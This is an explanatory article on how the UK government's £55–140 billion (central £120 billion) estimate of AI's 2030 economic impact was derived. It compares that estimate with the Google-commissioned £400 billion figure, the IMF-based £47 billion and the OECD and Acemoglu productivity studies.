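# The UK government's £120 billion estimate of AI's economic impact in 2030: how it was made, how it compares and what it means for policy

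## What the government said, and what the £120 billion measures

The UK government estimates that artificial intelligence could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to the country's output in 2030. Its central estimate is £120 billion, roughly 4% of what the economy would otherwise produce that year. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took growth rates from a 2025 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and converted them into pounds. The figure drew wide attention in early November 2026, when news outlets reported a minister's written answer to Parliament and compared the £120 billion with the £400 billion in the government's AI strategy of January 2025.

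### The question and the reply

On 9 October 2026 Ben Spencer, the Conservative MP for Runnymede and Weybridge and the party's shadow AI minister, tabled written parliamentary question 32092. He asked for the evidence behind a figure in the government's AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which had put the possible gain from wider use of AI at £400 billion by 2030. He also asked whether ministers would publish the analysis that produced it. Kanishka Narayan replied on 26 October. Narayan had become the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister in July, according to *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026).

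In the reply, published in full in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the £400 billion came from a 2023 report that Google commissioned and the consultancy Public First produced, and that the analysis was already public. Narayan said the government now had a "more recent assessment" of its own. According to that assessment, AI adoption together with data investment could raise UK productivity growth by between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points, which Narayan equated to £55–140 billion of gross value added in 2030. Narayan gave £120 billion as "the central adoption estimate".

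Narayan called these estimates "hugely uncertain". DSIT had used slightly milder words for the same numbers in January, when it called them "highly uncertain".

Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure or call it wrong, and Stan noted in a report for the technology site The Next Web that it had not been retracted. Narayan also did not explain how the two numbers relate. The reply describes the £400 billion as "value for the UK economy" and the newer range as gross value added, without saying whether those are the same thing. Calling the newer range "more recent" suggests that the lower figure is preferable, but the minister did not say so.

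### Why "cut" and "revised" need qualifying

Public First produced one number in 2023, and DSIT later produced another from different material. Some of the coverage treated the answer as a downgrade, although nobody had rerun the old calculation. The Argentine business site iProUP, for instance, headed its story *Reino Unido recorta el impacto económico de la IA a u$s160.000 millones* (2026), or "United Kingdom cuts AI's economic impact to 160 billion dollars".

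The lower range was also a year old when Narayan gave it to Spencer. It appeared on 21 October 2025 in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence on letting firms test AI products under relaxed regulation. A government press release of the same day, *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, included only the top of the range. Four weeks later, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the whole range when answering for DSIT in the House of Lords. The website Parallel Parliament reproduces her answer as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

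DSIT published its working on 28 January 2026 in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a training programme. Lloyd repeated the range in the Lords in April, in a second answer, on AI and productivity, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), a June policy paper on AI in business, opens with the range and cites the January explainer for the method in a footnote. The same month, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, used the top of the range in a speech, published as *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*.

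The calculation had been public for almost nine months when Narayan replied, and the press reports came in the following weeks. Ministers now quote a different number from the one in the action plan, so "revised" is fair in that sense, but it is misleading if it suggests that the government found and corrected a mistake in the £400 billion. The October answer added a minister's statement on the record that the £400 billion came from a report Google had commissioned, and a single round figure to stand for the range. That figure, £120 billion, appears to be rounded from the £117 billion that DSIT's January explainer gave for its middle scenario.

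### What kind of number it is

Gross value added, or GVA, is the value of what an economy produces minus the goods and services used up in producing it. A furniture maker who sells £100,000 of tables before tax, and spends £40,000 on wood, electricity and an accountant, contributes £60,000. The total for all producers in the country was about £2,568 billion in 2024, which DSIT used as the starting point for its calculation. GDP adds taxes on products to GVA and subtracts subsidies on them, so the VAT that customers pay on the tables counts towards GDP but not GVA.

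Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour of work. DSIT puts GVA per worker at about £77,000 in 2024, so a 1% increase would raise it to about £77,770. Elsewhere in the explainer, DSIT uses the same calculation to value its training programme. It estimates that 1% more output from each of 10 million trained workers would be worth over £7.5 billion a year. This estimate is separate from the £120 billion.

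The growth figures are in percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. If productivity growth rises from 1% to 1.4% a year, it has risen by 0.4 percentage points, or 40%. The OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points applies to the annual growth rate over a decade, so the effect builds up over time. An economy with an output of £1,000 would produce £1,105 after ten years of 1% growth and £1,149 after ten years of 1.4% growth, which is about 4% more.

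To express that build-up in pounds, DSIT needed a baseline, the path output would follow if AI added nothing further. It started from GVA in 2024 and applied the March 2025 growth forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster. Those forecasts imply growth of about 10.6% between 2024 and 2030, which brings the 2030 baseline to £2,840 billion.

The £120 billion is a level gain, meaning the amount by which output in 2030 would exceed the baseline for that year. With DSIT's unrounded figure of £117 billion, output in 2030 would be about £2,957 billion instead of £2,840 billion, a difference of 4.1%. The economy would grow by about 15% between 2024 and 2030 instead of 10.6%. The range of £55 billion to £140 billion is about 2% to 5% of the baseline.

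A cumulative gain is the sum of the level gains over several years. If AI raised output by £10 billion in one year, £20 billion in the next and £30 billion in the third, the level gain in the third year would be £30 billion and the cumulative gain £60 billion. DSIT published no cumulative total, but applying its published formula to each year from 2025 to 2030, with a baseline that grows evenly, gives level gains that rise from about £35 billion to £117 billion and add up to roughly £420 billion. This total is close to the action plan's £400 billion by coincidence, but the similarity shows how easily a reader could mistake one kind of figure for the other.

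The £120 billion is extra output, not money for the government to spend. It would reach people as wages and profits, and the Treasury would receive only the part collected in taxes. DSIT's figures for total GVA and GVA per worker imply a workforce of about 33 million, so £117 billion would be about £3,500 of extra output per worker. DSIT's calculation does not address how much of that would go to workers as pay.

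### How ministers and officials have worded it

The amounts barely changed between October 2025 and October 2026. The descriptions of them did.

| Date | Where | Amount | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | DSIT, call for evidence | £55–140 billion | "each year by 2030" | AI |
| 21 October 2025 | UK government, press release | £140 billion | no year for the pounds | AI |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd, via Parallel Parliament | £55–140 billion | in 2030 | AI adoption |
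| 28 January 2026 | UK government, explainer | £55–140 billion | in 2030 | AI adoption |
| 28 April 2026 | Lloyd, via Parallel Parliament | £55–140 billion | by 2030 | AI adoption |
| 8 June 2026 | UK government, policy paper | £55–140 billion | by 2030 | AI adoption |
| June 2026 | Reeves, speech | up to £140 billion | by 2035 | AI |
| 26 October 2026 | Narayan, via UK Parliament | £55–140 billion, central £120 billion | in 2030 | AI adoption and data investment |

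"In 2030" is the accurate wording, because the calculation estimates how much larger the economy would be in that one year. "By 2030" is less precise and could be read as a running total. "Each year by 2030" could suggest a new gain of £55–140 billion every year until then. The press release came closest to suggesting this, because it put growth of 1.3 percentage points "every year" next to £140 billion. On a baseline of £2,840 billion, one year of additional growth at that rate is worth about £37 billion, so reaching £140 billion takes several years.

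Reeves's date of 2035 is harder to reconcile with DSIT's method. In DSIT's most optimistic scenario, AI raises output by 13.5% in 2034, while £140 billion is about 5% of output in 2030. On DSIT's assumptions, the top of the range for 2035 would be far higher than Reeves's figure. The speech most likely combined DSIT's amount for 2030 with the OECD's ten-year horizon.

Several of these texts are also unclear about who made the estimate. The press release credits only the OECD, and Lloyd's answers combine the OECD's growth rates and DSIT's figures in pounds in one sentence without distinguishing their sources. The call for evidence is clearer, stating in a footnote that the range is based on OECD figures but reflects "DSIT analysis and assumptions and is not an official OECD estimate".

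DSIT worked through three scenarios, in which businesses take up AI slowly, at a medium pace or rapidly. The central figure of £120 billion comes from the medium scenario. It is well above £97.5 billion, the midpoint between £55 billion and £140 billion. The three scenarios add 0.39, 0.97 and 1.27 percentage points to annual growth, so the medium one is much nearer the top than the bottom. DSIT attached no probabilities to the scenarios, and nothing in its explainer shows that £120 billion is the most likely outcome or the average of the possible ones.

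The phrase "AI adoption and data investment" attributes part of the gain to data investment. Every earlier document in the series credits AI or its adoption alone, and none explains what data investment would add. The published calculation has no term for it. The explainer attributes the width of the range to how fast adoption proceeds and whether firms get software that complements AI. Narayan gave exactly the same range as the earlier documents, so data investment does not seem to add a separate amount.

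Narayan may have had in mind the data that firms need before they can use AI well. The June policy paper describes fragmented and poor-quality data as a constraint on adoption, and Reeves told the summit that businesses in almost every sector name access to good data as a barrier to growth. If so, firms would need better data to reach the adoption rates in DSIT's scenarios, and the £120 billion already includes the benefit of that data.

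## Where the £400 billion and other earlier figures came from

The £400 billion estimate first appeared in July 2023, in Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*. Google had asked the consultancy to measure what Google's products were worth to British families, workers and businesses, and much of the report is about Search, Maps, YouTube and Android. Public First estimated that these products would support £118 billion of economic activity in 2023. The AI estimate takes up a few sentences, and six bullet points in the methodology describe Public First's approach.

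### From work tasks to pounds

Public First began with O\*NET, a US database that lists 17,000 work tasks across about 800 occupations. It had a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, rate how likely AI was to at least halve the time each task takes. It then weighted the tasks by their importance, frequency and relevance to each occupation, and worked out what share of each occupation's work AI could take on. It combined the occupations into broader categories according to their share of US employment and their average wage bill, and matched US occupations to British ones using its own conversion table. Finally, it assumed that the full economic effect would take 10 to 20 years to arrive, as it had with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy.

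An imaginary payroll clerk enters hours (50% of the job by weight), answers questions from staff (30%) and investigates errors (20%). If the language model rates AI as able to halve the time needed for the first two tasks, the job scores 80%. A clerk who used AI for both would save about 40% of the working day. If only a quarter of payroll clerks did so, the occupation would save 10%. Output would rise only if the clerks, or the people their employers no longer needed, spent the freed time producing something else.

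The published method ends with the 80% figure. It gives no adoption rate for 2030, no estimate of the time workers would actually save, and no way of converting time into money. Public First must have made assumptions about each of these to reach a figure in pounds, but the methodology does not include them. Public First also did not name the language model or say whether people who do the jobs checked its ratings.

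The experiments that Public First cited give mixed support to a threshold of one half. In one, AI raised programmers' productivity by 55%. In another, it cut the time customer support agents took to resolve a case by 14%, well short of half.

Public First also wrote that the £400 billion would bring £200 billion in extra revenue for public services, half the gain. On the same page it estimated that an economy 16% larger would have provided a little over £150 billion for public services. On DSIT's figure for 2024, 16% of the economy is about £410 billion. Public First did not explain why its revenue estimates for two gains of similar size differ by almost £50 billion.

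### A level gain, most likely

Public First never stated whether the £400 billion was a level gain or a cumulative one. It valued help for disabled workers at £30 billion "per year" and better digital skills at £4.8 billion "a year", but used no such phrase for the £400 billion.

The growth rate is the best evidence that the £400 billion is an increase in the economy's annual output rather than a cumulative total. Public First equated the £400 billion with annual growth of 2.6%, which Google later described as annualised GDP growth. Starting from DSIT's figure of £2,568 billion for 2024, growth of 2.6% a year would make the economy about £430 billion larger after six years and £505 billion larger after seven, which is reasonably close to "over £400 billion". A cumulative gain of £400 billion over seven years would need extra growth of only about 0.6% a year, far below 2.6%.

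If £400 billion is read as the amount AI adds to annual output in 2030, it is about 14% of DSIT's baseline for that year, compared with 4.1% in DSIT's medium scenario. Even in DSIT's rapid scenario, AI does not add as much as 13.5% until 2034.

It is less clear whether the 2.6% would come on top of ordinary growth, because the report does not give enough detail. If AI alone created the £400 billion, as Public First wrote, the 2.6% should be additional. The OBR forecasts that DSIT used imply growth of about 1.7% a year without AI, so total growth would be around 4.3%. But Public First described the gain as "enough to end the recent growth stagnation", which is a very modest description of growth above 4%. If 2.6% was instead meant as the economy's whole growth rate, much of the £400 billion would be growth that forecasters expected anyway, and AI's share would be about £155 billion.

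Public First also estimated in the same report that AI tools could save the average worker over 100 hours a year, which implies a smaller gain. For someone who works 1,600 hours a year, that is about 6%, and 6% of DSIT's 2030 baseline is £170 billion. To reach £400 billion, the average worker would have to save more than 200 hours and turn all of them into extra output. Public First gave no date for the 100 hours, so it may have expected the saving to grow, but it did not say so.

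The assumption that the full effect takes 10 to 20 years is also hard to reconcile with a 2030 date. Counting from 2023, the full effect would arrive between 2033 and 2043. If the gains came in equal yearly steps, between 35% and 70% of them would be in place by 2030, so a £400 billion gain that year would imply a final gain of about £570 billion to £1.1 trillion. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, which would make the implied final gain larger. For comparison, Public First's *Unlocking the UK’s AI Potential*, a report for Microsoft, credits digital technology with creating over £400 billion for the UK economy in the whole era of the personal computer.

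### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation estimates the gains from work AI could speed up, and none of its published steps subtracts any losses. HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report* noted at the time that the estimate took no account of the impact on some jobs and businesses. A worker whose job disappears may spend months unemployed or move to less productive work, and a firm that loses its customers to a competitor with better AI stops contributing to output. Information Age's *Google predicts £400bn AI boost for UK economy* reports that Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google in the UK, acknowledged that some jobs would clearly go and said that "a whole new set of jobs" would appear.

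The six steps also do not subtract the cost of software, computing power and training, or the time people spend checking what AI produces. Much of the money British firms spend on AI goes to suppliers abroad, and payments for imported services do not count towards UK output.

Some omissions would instead lower the figure. In 2023, a language model rated which tasks AI could do, and new ratings would probably include more tasks. The method also covers only existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. It is not known how far these gaps make £400 billion too high or too low, but they make the figure closer to a measure of potential than to a forecast.

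### How the number travelled

Google also presented the figure as potential. It wrote in the blog post *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), which announced the report, that AI-powered innovation could create over £400 billion "under the right conditions". It used the figure again in *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (September 2024), a paper of policy proposals in which Weinstein warned that the benefits "will not come automatically".

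By then the government had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national plan for AI. His team accessed the Public First report on 15 October 2024, according to a footnote in the plan. The UK government published the resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025. The plan cites the £400 billion at the start of its section on barriers to adoption in the private sector. It is formally an independent report by Clifford, which the science secretary presented to Parliament, though people often call the £400 billion the government's figure. Ministers adopted the figure along with the plan and agreed to take forward its 50 recommendations.

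The most prominent official use of the £400 billion figure was by Skills England, the government's skills agency, in the press release *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap* on 29 October 2025.

| Date | Who | Wording | Source credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Public First | generative AI tools "could create over £400 billion in value" | its own model |
| July 2023 | Google | AI-powered innovation could create over £400 billion "under the right conditions" | Public First |
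| September 2024 | Google | AI-powered innovation "could create over £400 billion in economic value" | Google and Public First's report |
| January 2025 | UK government, Action Plan | AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion" | Public First, in a footnote |
| October 2025 | UK government, Skills England | AI adoption could boost the economy by "up to £400 billion" | the Action Plan |

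Every version of the claim kept the word "could", so none strictly promised £400 billion, but other wording changed. Generative AI, the subject of Public First's method, became AI in general. "Value" became economic growth. Google's phrase "right conditions" disappeared, although the Action Plan's recommendations are in effect a list of conditions. Public First wrote "over £400 billion", which makes the figure a minimum, while Skills England wrote "up to", which makes it a maximum. None of these changes was based on new analysis.

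The Skills England headline departed furthest from the original estimate. A "£400bn AI skills gap" suggests that a lack of skills is costing the country £400 billion, or that training would recover it. Public First had estimated AI's potential value to the whole economy, with no separate figure for skills.

DSIT had already published its range of £55–140 billion on 21 October 2025, eight days before the press release. Skills England used the old number again in a later announcement, *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers*, which states that AI "has the potential to add £400 billion to the economy by 2030". That announcement also promotes the AI Skills Boost programme, whose explainer contains DSIT's calculation. For some time, different parts of government were therefore using figures for 2030 that differed by a factor of about three.

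### The £47 billion a year

A third official number dates from the same day as the Action Plan. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the press release that launched the plan, cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI, if "fully embraced", could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. The press release valued this at "up to an average £47 billion" each year over a decade. The government already knew of the IMF estimate, which ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption* had mentioned when reporting that ministers had commissioned Clifford.

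The two documents available that morning gave different figures, £47 billion a year in one and £400 billion by 2030 in the other, with no explanation of how the two were related. The press release shows no working, but £47 billion is 1.5% of about £3.1 trillion, a plausible average for the UK's GDP over the following decade. It therefore appears to be the extra output that each year adds to the gains of previous years. If so, the economy would be about £94 billion larger than otherwise after two years and about £470 billion larger after ten.

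The alternative is to read £47 billion as the average gain in the level of output over the decade. That gain would require less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, a fifth of the IMF's figure.

Most of the difference disappears when both numbers are expressed as extra output in 2030. Six years of an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth would raise output in 2030 by about 9%, or £265 billion on DSIT's baseline. The £400 billion is then about one and a half times the IMF-based figure, rather than more than eight times, as the published numbers suggested. The rest of the gap remains because the two sources differ on growth, with Public First's 2.6% a year well above the IMF's 1.5 points.

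The IMF-based figure was a best case. The two sentences in the press release qualify it with "if AI is fully embraced", "as much as", "if fully realised" and "up to". It would come to £265 billion in 2030, nearly twice the top of the range that DSIT published nine months later.

### Whether the government hid the source

The complaint about the £400 billion figure is that ministers relied on it without telling the public that Google had paid for it. Google sells AI products, so it gains if the government encourages firms to adopt them. It also used the Public First report to argue for policies including a national skills service, a publicly supported research cloud and a requirement to assess how new policies affect innovation.

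The complaint has some basis. The sentence in the Action Plan does not mention Google. Its footnote names Public First and the title *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, so an attentive reader could guess at a connection, but it dates the report to 2024 and does not state that Google commissioned it. Skills England credited only the Action Plan, not the original source. The same press release quotes Google's director of public policy in the UK on the "productivity boost worth billions" that AI could bring, without mentioning that Google had paid for the research behind the headline number.

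Google and Public First were open about the arrangement. Weinstein's foreword to the report states that Google commissioned it. Public First added that all the estimates were its own and that Google had not supplied additional data or endorsed them. Press coverage in 2023 also made the connection clear. The Independent's *AI tech shift is ‘most profound’ seen in our lifetimes* attributed the £400 billion to "a report by tech giant Google", and HRreview and Information Age named Google in their headlines. By 2025, official documents no longer mentioned the link.

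The disclosure addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of bias, because a consultancy can choose its own assumptions and still know which result would please its client. Public First's statement that Google did not endorse the estimates means little in practice, because Weinstein promoted the £400 billion in the foreword and Google built a policy paper around it a year later. The gaps in the published method are a better reason for doubt than Google's sponsorship, which does not show that the figure is wrong, and they would matter just as much if a university had produced the report.

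UK rules allow ministers to quote outside research. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should be mindful of the Code of Practice for Statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for that code, asks departments to give the sources of figures they use in public, publish the underlying data where they can, and explain the limitations. Under the Aqua Book, which is government guidance, officials who produce analysis themselves should also document their assumptions, have the work checked and be open about uncertainty.

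By those standards the Action Plan did the minimum. Its footnote led to the source, but it left out the sponsor, the conditions and the assumption that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years. The Skills England headline is harder to defend, because it changed what the number measured. Narayan's answer in October 2026 named both Google and Public First, and the Action Plan could have named them without taking up more space.

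Narayan had less support for telling Spencer that the underlying analysis was "already publicly available". The report is public, and Public First wrote, next to a description of its polling, that readers could download full tables of its data. But the six bullet points omit the task ratings, the adoption path and the conversion into pounds, so nobody can reproduce the £400 billion from them. DSIT's explainer includes the growth rates, baseline and formula behind the £117 billion, so readers can check the newer figure and challenge its assumptions.

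## The OECD study that supplies the growth rates

DSIT took its three growth rates for the UK (0.39, 0.97 and 1.27 percentage points a year) from a June 2025 working paper by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal, Katharina Laengle and Matthias Schief of the OECD's economics department. DSIT's results in pounds are almost proportional to these rates, so halving the central rate of 0.97 would reduce the central estimate from £120 billion to a little under £60 billion.

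In a summary of their paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) give the UK and the United States the same range for AI's contribution to annual productivity growth, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. They cite estimates that computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s. At the top of the UK range, AI would therefore add about as much to British productivity growth as those technologies added to American growth during that boom. The economists also note that their paper does not necessarily represent the OECD's official views. The UK government explainer leaves out that caveat and attributes the range to the OECD.

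### From a faster task to a more productive sector

Filippucci and colleagues started with experiments on individual workers and scaled the results up. For each sector of the economy they multiplied three numbers:

*sector gain = gain per task × exposure × adoption*

The gain per task is how much more productive people become at a task when they use AI. In experiments like those Public First cited, it ranged from around 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. Filippucci and colleagues assumed 30% for every sector. Their summary describes this as the average of the three most precise estimates, but the OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (conference slides, October 2025) describes it as the average of the four most precise.

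They chose precise estimates, meaning those with small margins of error, as a safeguard because researchers may tend to run experiments on tasks that suit AI. But a large experiment on such a task would also have a small margin of error. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* describes a UK model based on the same formula, in which BCG assumed only 15% wherever it lacked strong evidence for a sector. That figure was the average of 15 results for scheduling, email and simple writing, which ranged from 2.5% to 45.9%. Because the OECD formula multiplies its inputs, using 15% in every sector would halve the UK range to about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

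Exposure is the share of a sector's tasks for which AI could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. Filippucci and colleagues used Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of the tasks in O\*NET, the US database that Public First also used. The baseline version of the ratings covers what the language models of 2023 could do by themselves, and the "expanded capabilities" version adds what they could do with extra software, such as a program that lets a model search a company's files. Depending on the version, 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed in finance, IT, publishing and professional services, compared with about 10% to 30% in agriculture, mining and construction.

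The exposure ratings imply a gain larger than 30%. Someone who finishes a task in half the time produces twice as much per hour, a gain of 100%. By using 30% for exposed tasks, the OECD economists assumed that firms will get much less out of AI than the ratings suggest is possible, which is one of the more cautious choices in the study.

Adoption is the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core business functions. A firm does not count as an adopter just because an employee occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot. The formula assumes that each adopter uses AI for all of its exposed tasks, which few firms would do at first, and this raises the result. It also leaves out lighter use at other firms, which lowers the result.

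To project adoption ten years ahead, Filippucci and colleagues looked at how earlier technologies spread. Adoption typically follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. In the United States, according to the OECD slides, it rose by 23 percentage points for electricity, 40 for computers and the internet, and 60 for mobile phones. The electricity figure covers businesses, while the mobile phone figure covers individuals. Buying a phone is quicker than putting AI into a firm's core functions, which requires changing how people work, so mobile phones are a generous model for the fastest scenario.

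An imaginary accountancy sector shows how the formula works. It has 100 firms of equal size, which together produce £10 billion a year, and 70% of their work is exposed to AI. Over ten years, 42 more firms adopt AI. Each becomes 30% more productive at the exposed 70% of its work, which raises its overall productivity by 21%. Because these firms make up 42% of the sector, the sector's productivity rises by 8.8%, and it produces £10.88 billion a year with the same staff and equipment. In a construction sector with 20% exposure and the same adoption, the gain would be 2.5%.

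### From sectors to the whole economy

The national figure is the sum of the sector gains, each weighted by the sector's share of the economy's value added. The justification is Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small productivity gain in one sector raises national productivity in proportion to the sector's size.

Suppose a quarter of an economy resembles the accountancy sector above, a quarter resembles construction, and the other half has 50% exposure and a gain of 6.3%. The three parts contribute 2.2, 0.6 and 3.15 percentage points, so the economy gains about 6% over ten years.

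This sum can be too high if demand does not keep up. When a sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and customers may not buy enough extra output to make up for the lower prices. The sector then shrinks as a share of the economy, and sectors that have barely improved count for more. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. *Miracle or Myth?*, a set of slides from May 2025 (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), gives American computer and electronics manufacturing as an example. Its productivity rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, yet its share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

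The three economists had dealt with this problem in an earlier study of the United States. As Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, explain, they used a model in which sectors buy from one another and both prices and demand respond to productivity. They split the result into two parts:

*national gain = weighted sum of sector gains + Baumol effect*

The Baumol effect is negative when productivity rises unevenly and demand is inflexible. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, half give legal advice and half provide home care. AI makes the legal advisers 20% more productive and does nothing for the carers, so the weighted sum of the gains is 10%. If customers always want the two services in equal amounts, about five advisers have to become carers, and output of both services rises by 9.1%. If the advisers cannot change jobs, nobody wants their extra advice and the gain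 disappears.

When productivity gains are modest, adjustment between sectors matters more than the Baumol effect. In two of the three main US scenarios, workers and capital could move freely between sectors and customers bought more of what became cheaper. In the third, demand was very inflexible and workers and capital could not move, which lowered the gain. In the G7 study, Filippucci and colleagues described their projections as the product of task gains, exposure and adoption, with no separate term for demand. The UK rates therefore seem to include no deduction for workers stuck in the wrong sector.

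The last step turns total factor productivity into labour productivity. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain. Filippucci and colleagues put the 30% task gain in this category, on the grounds that a worker who finishes early also frees up a computer and office space. Higher total factor productivity makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it, and output per worker rises further. BCG writes the conversion as follows:

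*labour productivity gain = total factor productivity gain ÷ labour's share of income*

With a conventional labour share of about two thirds, the labour productivity gain is 1.5 times the total factor productivity gain. The OECD's 2024 results for the United States fit this pattern, at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. In the imaginary economy above, a 6% gain in total factor productivity over ten years becomes a 9% gain in labour productivity, or almost 0.9 points a year. If the same ratio holds for the UK, about a third of each growth rate that DSIT used comes from extra investment that the method assumes firms will make.

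### The three UK scenarios

DSIT's explainer lists the UK growth rates together with adoption rates that DSIT read off a chart in the OECD paper. All three scenarios start from 5% adoption in 2024.

| Scenario | Extra labour productivity growth a year | Adoption in 2034 | Technology it follows | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.39 points | 30% | Electricity | Language models of 2023 |
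| Medium | 0.97 points | 47% | Computers and the internet | The same models with extra software |
| Rapid | 1.27 points | 60% | Mobile phones | The same models with extra software |

The slow scenario assumes less capable AI as well as slower adoption, although the scenarios' names refer only to the speed of adoption. The increase in adoption is about 1.7 times as large in the medium scenario as in the slow one (42 percentage points against 25), but the growth rate is 2.5 times as high. The extra software assumed in the medium scenario accounts for the rest of the difference. Only adoption differs between the medium and rapid scenarios, and both the increase in adoption and the growth rate are 31% higher in the rapid one.

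Medium adoption without the extra software would therefore add about 0.66 points a year instead of 0.97. With DSIT's conversion into pounds, the central estimate would be just under £80 billion instead of £117 billion. Narayan called £120 billion "the central adoption estimate", but a third of it depends on the extra software. The OECD study also has no UK scenario that combines slow adoption with the extra software, so the range from 0.39 to 1.27 mixes uncertainty about the speed of adoption with uncertainty about the software.

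The assumption about software is fairly modest. DSIT says it involves no significant improvement in AI capabilities, because the underlying models are still those of 2023, but BCG describes the OECD scenarios as assuming "expanded future AI capabilities". Both descriptions are defensible, because when Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings, the software had not yet been developed but the models it would run on already existed.

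Filippucci and colleagues estimated the UK's 5% starting adoption rate because the UK's official survey asked firms about AI in a way that differed too much from most other countries' surveys for them to use it. They based the estimate on the UK's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of sectors, using the relationship between these factors and adoption in other countries. Japan was the only other G7 country for which they had to do this.

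### Why the UK ranks near the top of the G7

The UK and the United States share the highest range in the study, while Japan and Italy have the lowest, at 0.2 to 0.8 points. One reason is that the five sectors most exposed to AI (IT services, telecoms, publishing and media, finance, and professional services) make up about a quarter of the US economy and 23% of the UK's, compared with around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany.

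The other reason is adoption. Depending on the scenario, it is projected to reach 30% to 60% by 2034 in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. The countries rank in roughly the same order as in the estimates of current adoption.

Adoption appears to matter more than the mix of sectors. If 8% of the UK economy moved from sectors with 70% exposure to sectors with 20%, average exposure would fall from around 50% to 46%, and the growth rate would fall by about a twelfth. The gap in growth rates between the UK and the lowest countries is much larger. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) report in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* that Italy and Japan gain about half as much as the United States if AI spreads as computers did. In the slow scenario, too, the lowest adoption rate and the lowest growth rate are both half the UK's. The countries'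 economies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the UK's high ranking depends largely on an adoption rate that the economists had to estimate.

The IMF reached a similar view of the UK's position using a different method. Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* that nearly two thirds of British workers are in occupations exposed to AI. More than half of these workers are in jobs where AI is more likely to help them than to replace them. Labour costs in the UK are also above the OECD average, so each hour AI saves is worth more to an employer.

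### Why Acemoglu's result is so much smaller

The OECD study adapts a method from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu's calculation is the best-known case for expecting little economic gain from AI over the next decade. He estimates that AI will raise annual US labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points over that period.

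Acemoglu also multiplied a few numbers together, starting from the premise that 19.9% of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. The saving in labour costs on each such task was 27%, the average from two experiments. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a study of AI-assisted translation, explains that Acemoglu then multiplied by 0.57 because labour accounts for only part of the cost of a task. The product is 0.7% over ten years.

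The OECD's medium scenario for the UK can be set out in the same way. A national exposure figure of about 50% reproduces its growth rate of 0.97 points, although Filippucci and colleagues did not base the scenario on a single national figure.

| Input | Acemoglu, United States | OECD medium scenario, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | about 50% |
| Share of these that firms start using AI for within ten years | 23% | 42% |
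| Gain per task | 27% | 30% |
| Part of the gain that counts as total factor productivity | 57% | 100% |
| Total factor productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | about 6.3% |

The OECD result is nine times as large, mainly because of three assumptions. Higher exposure multiplies the result by 2.5, faster adoption by 1.8 and the treatment of labour costs by 1.75. The higher gain per task, which comes from the experiments, adds only about a tenth.

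Acemoglu's 23% is the easiest of these inputs to challenge. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. A firm may have to pay for a separate computer vision system for each use, whereas a single language model can serve thousands of firms and many kinds of task, so using it should be profitable more often. Acemoglu has a stronger case on labour costs. A faster worker leaves a desk and a laptop free, but the firm gains only if it finds another use for them. Multiplying the OECD's medium scenario by 0.57 would lower the UK growth rate to about 0.55 points.

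Acemoglu thought even the small result might be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the reason: most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and complex work that depends on context will be harder to automate. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) adds that if firms automate the easy tasks first, each further round of automation should bring a smaller return. The OECD formula does not include this decline, so the last firm to adopt AI gains as much as the first from the same exposure.

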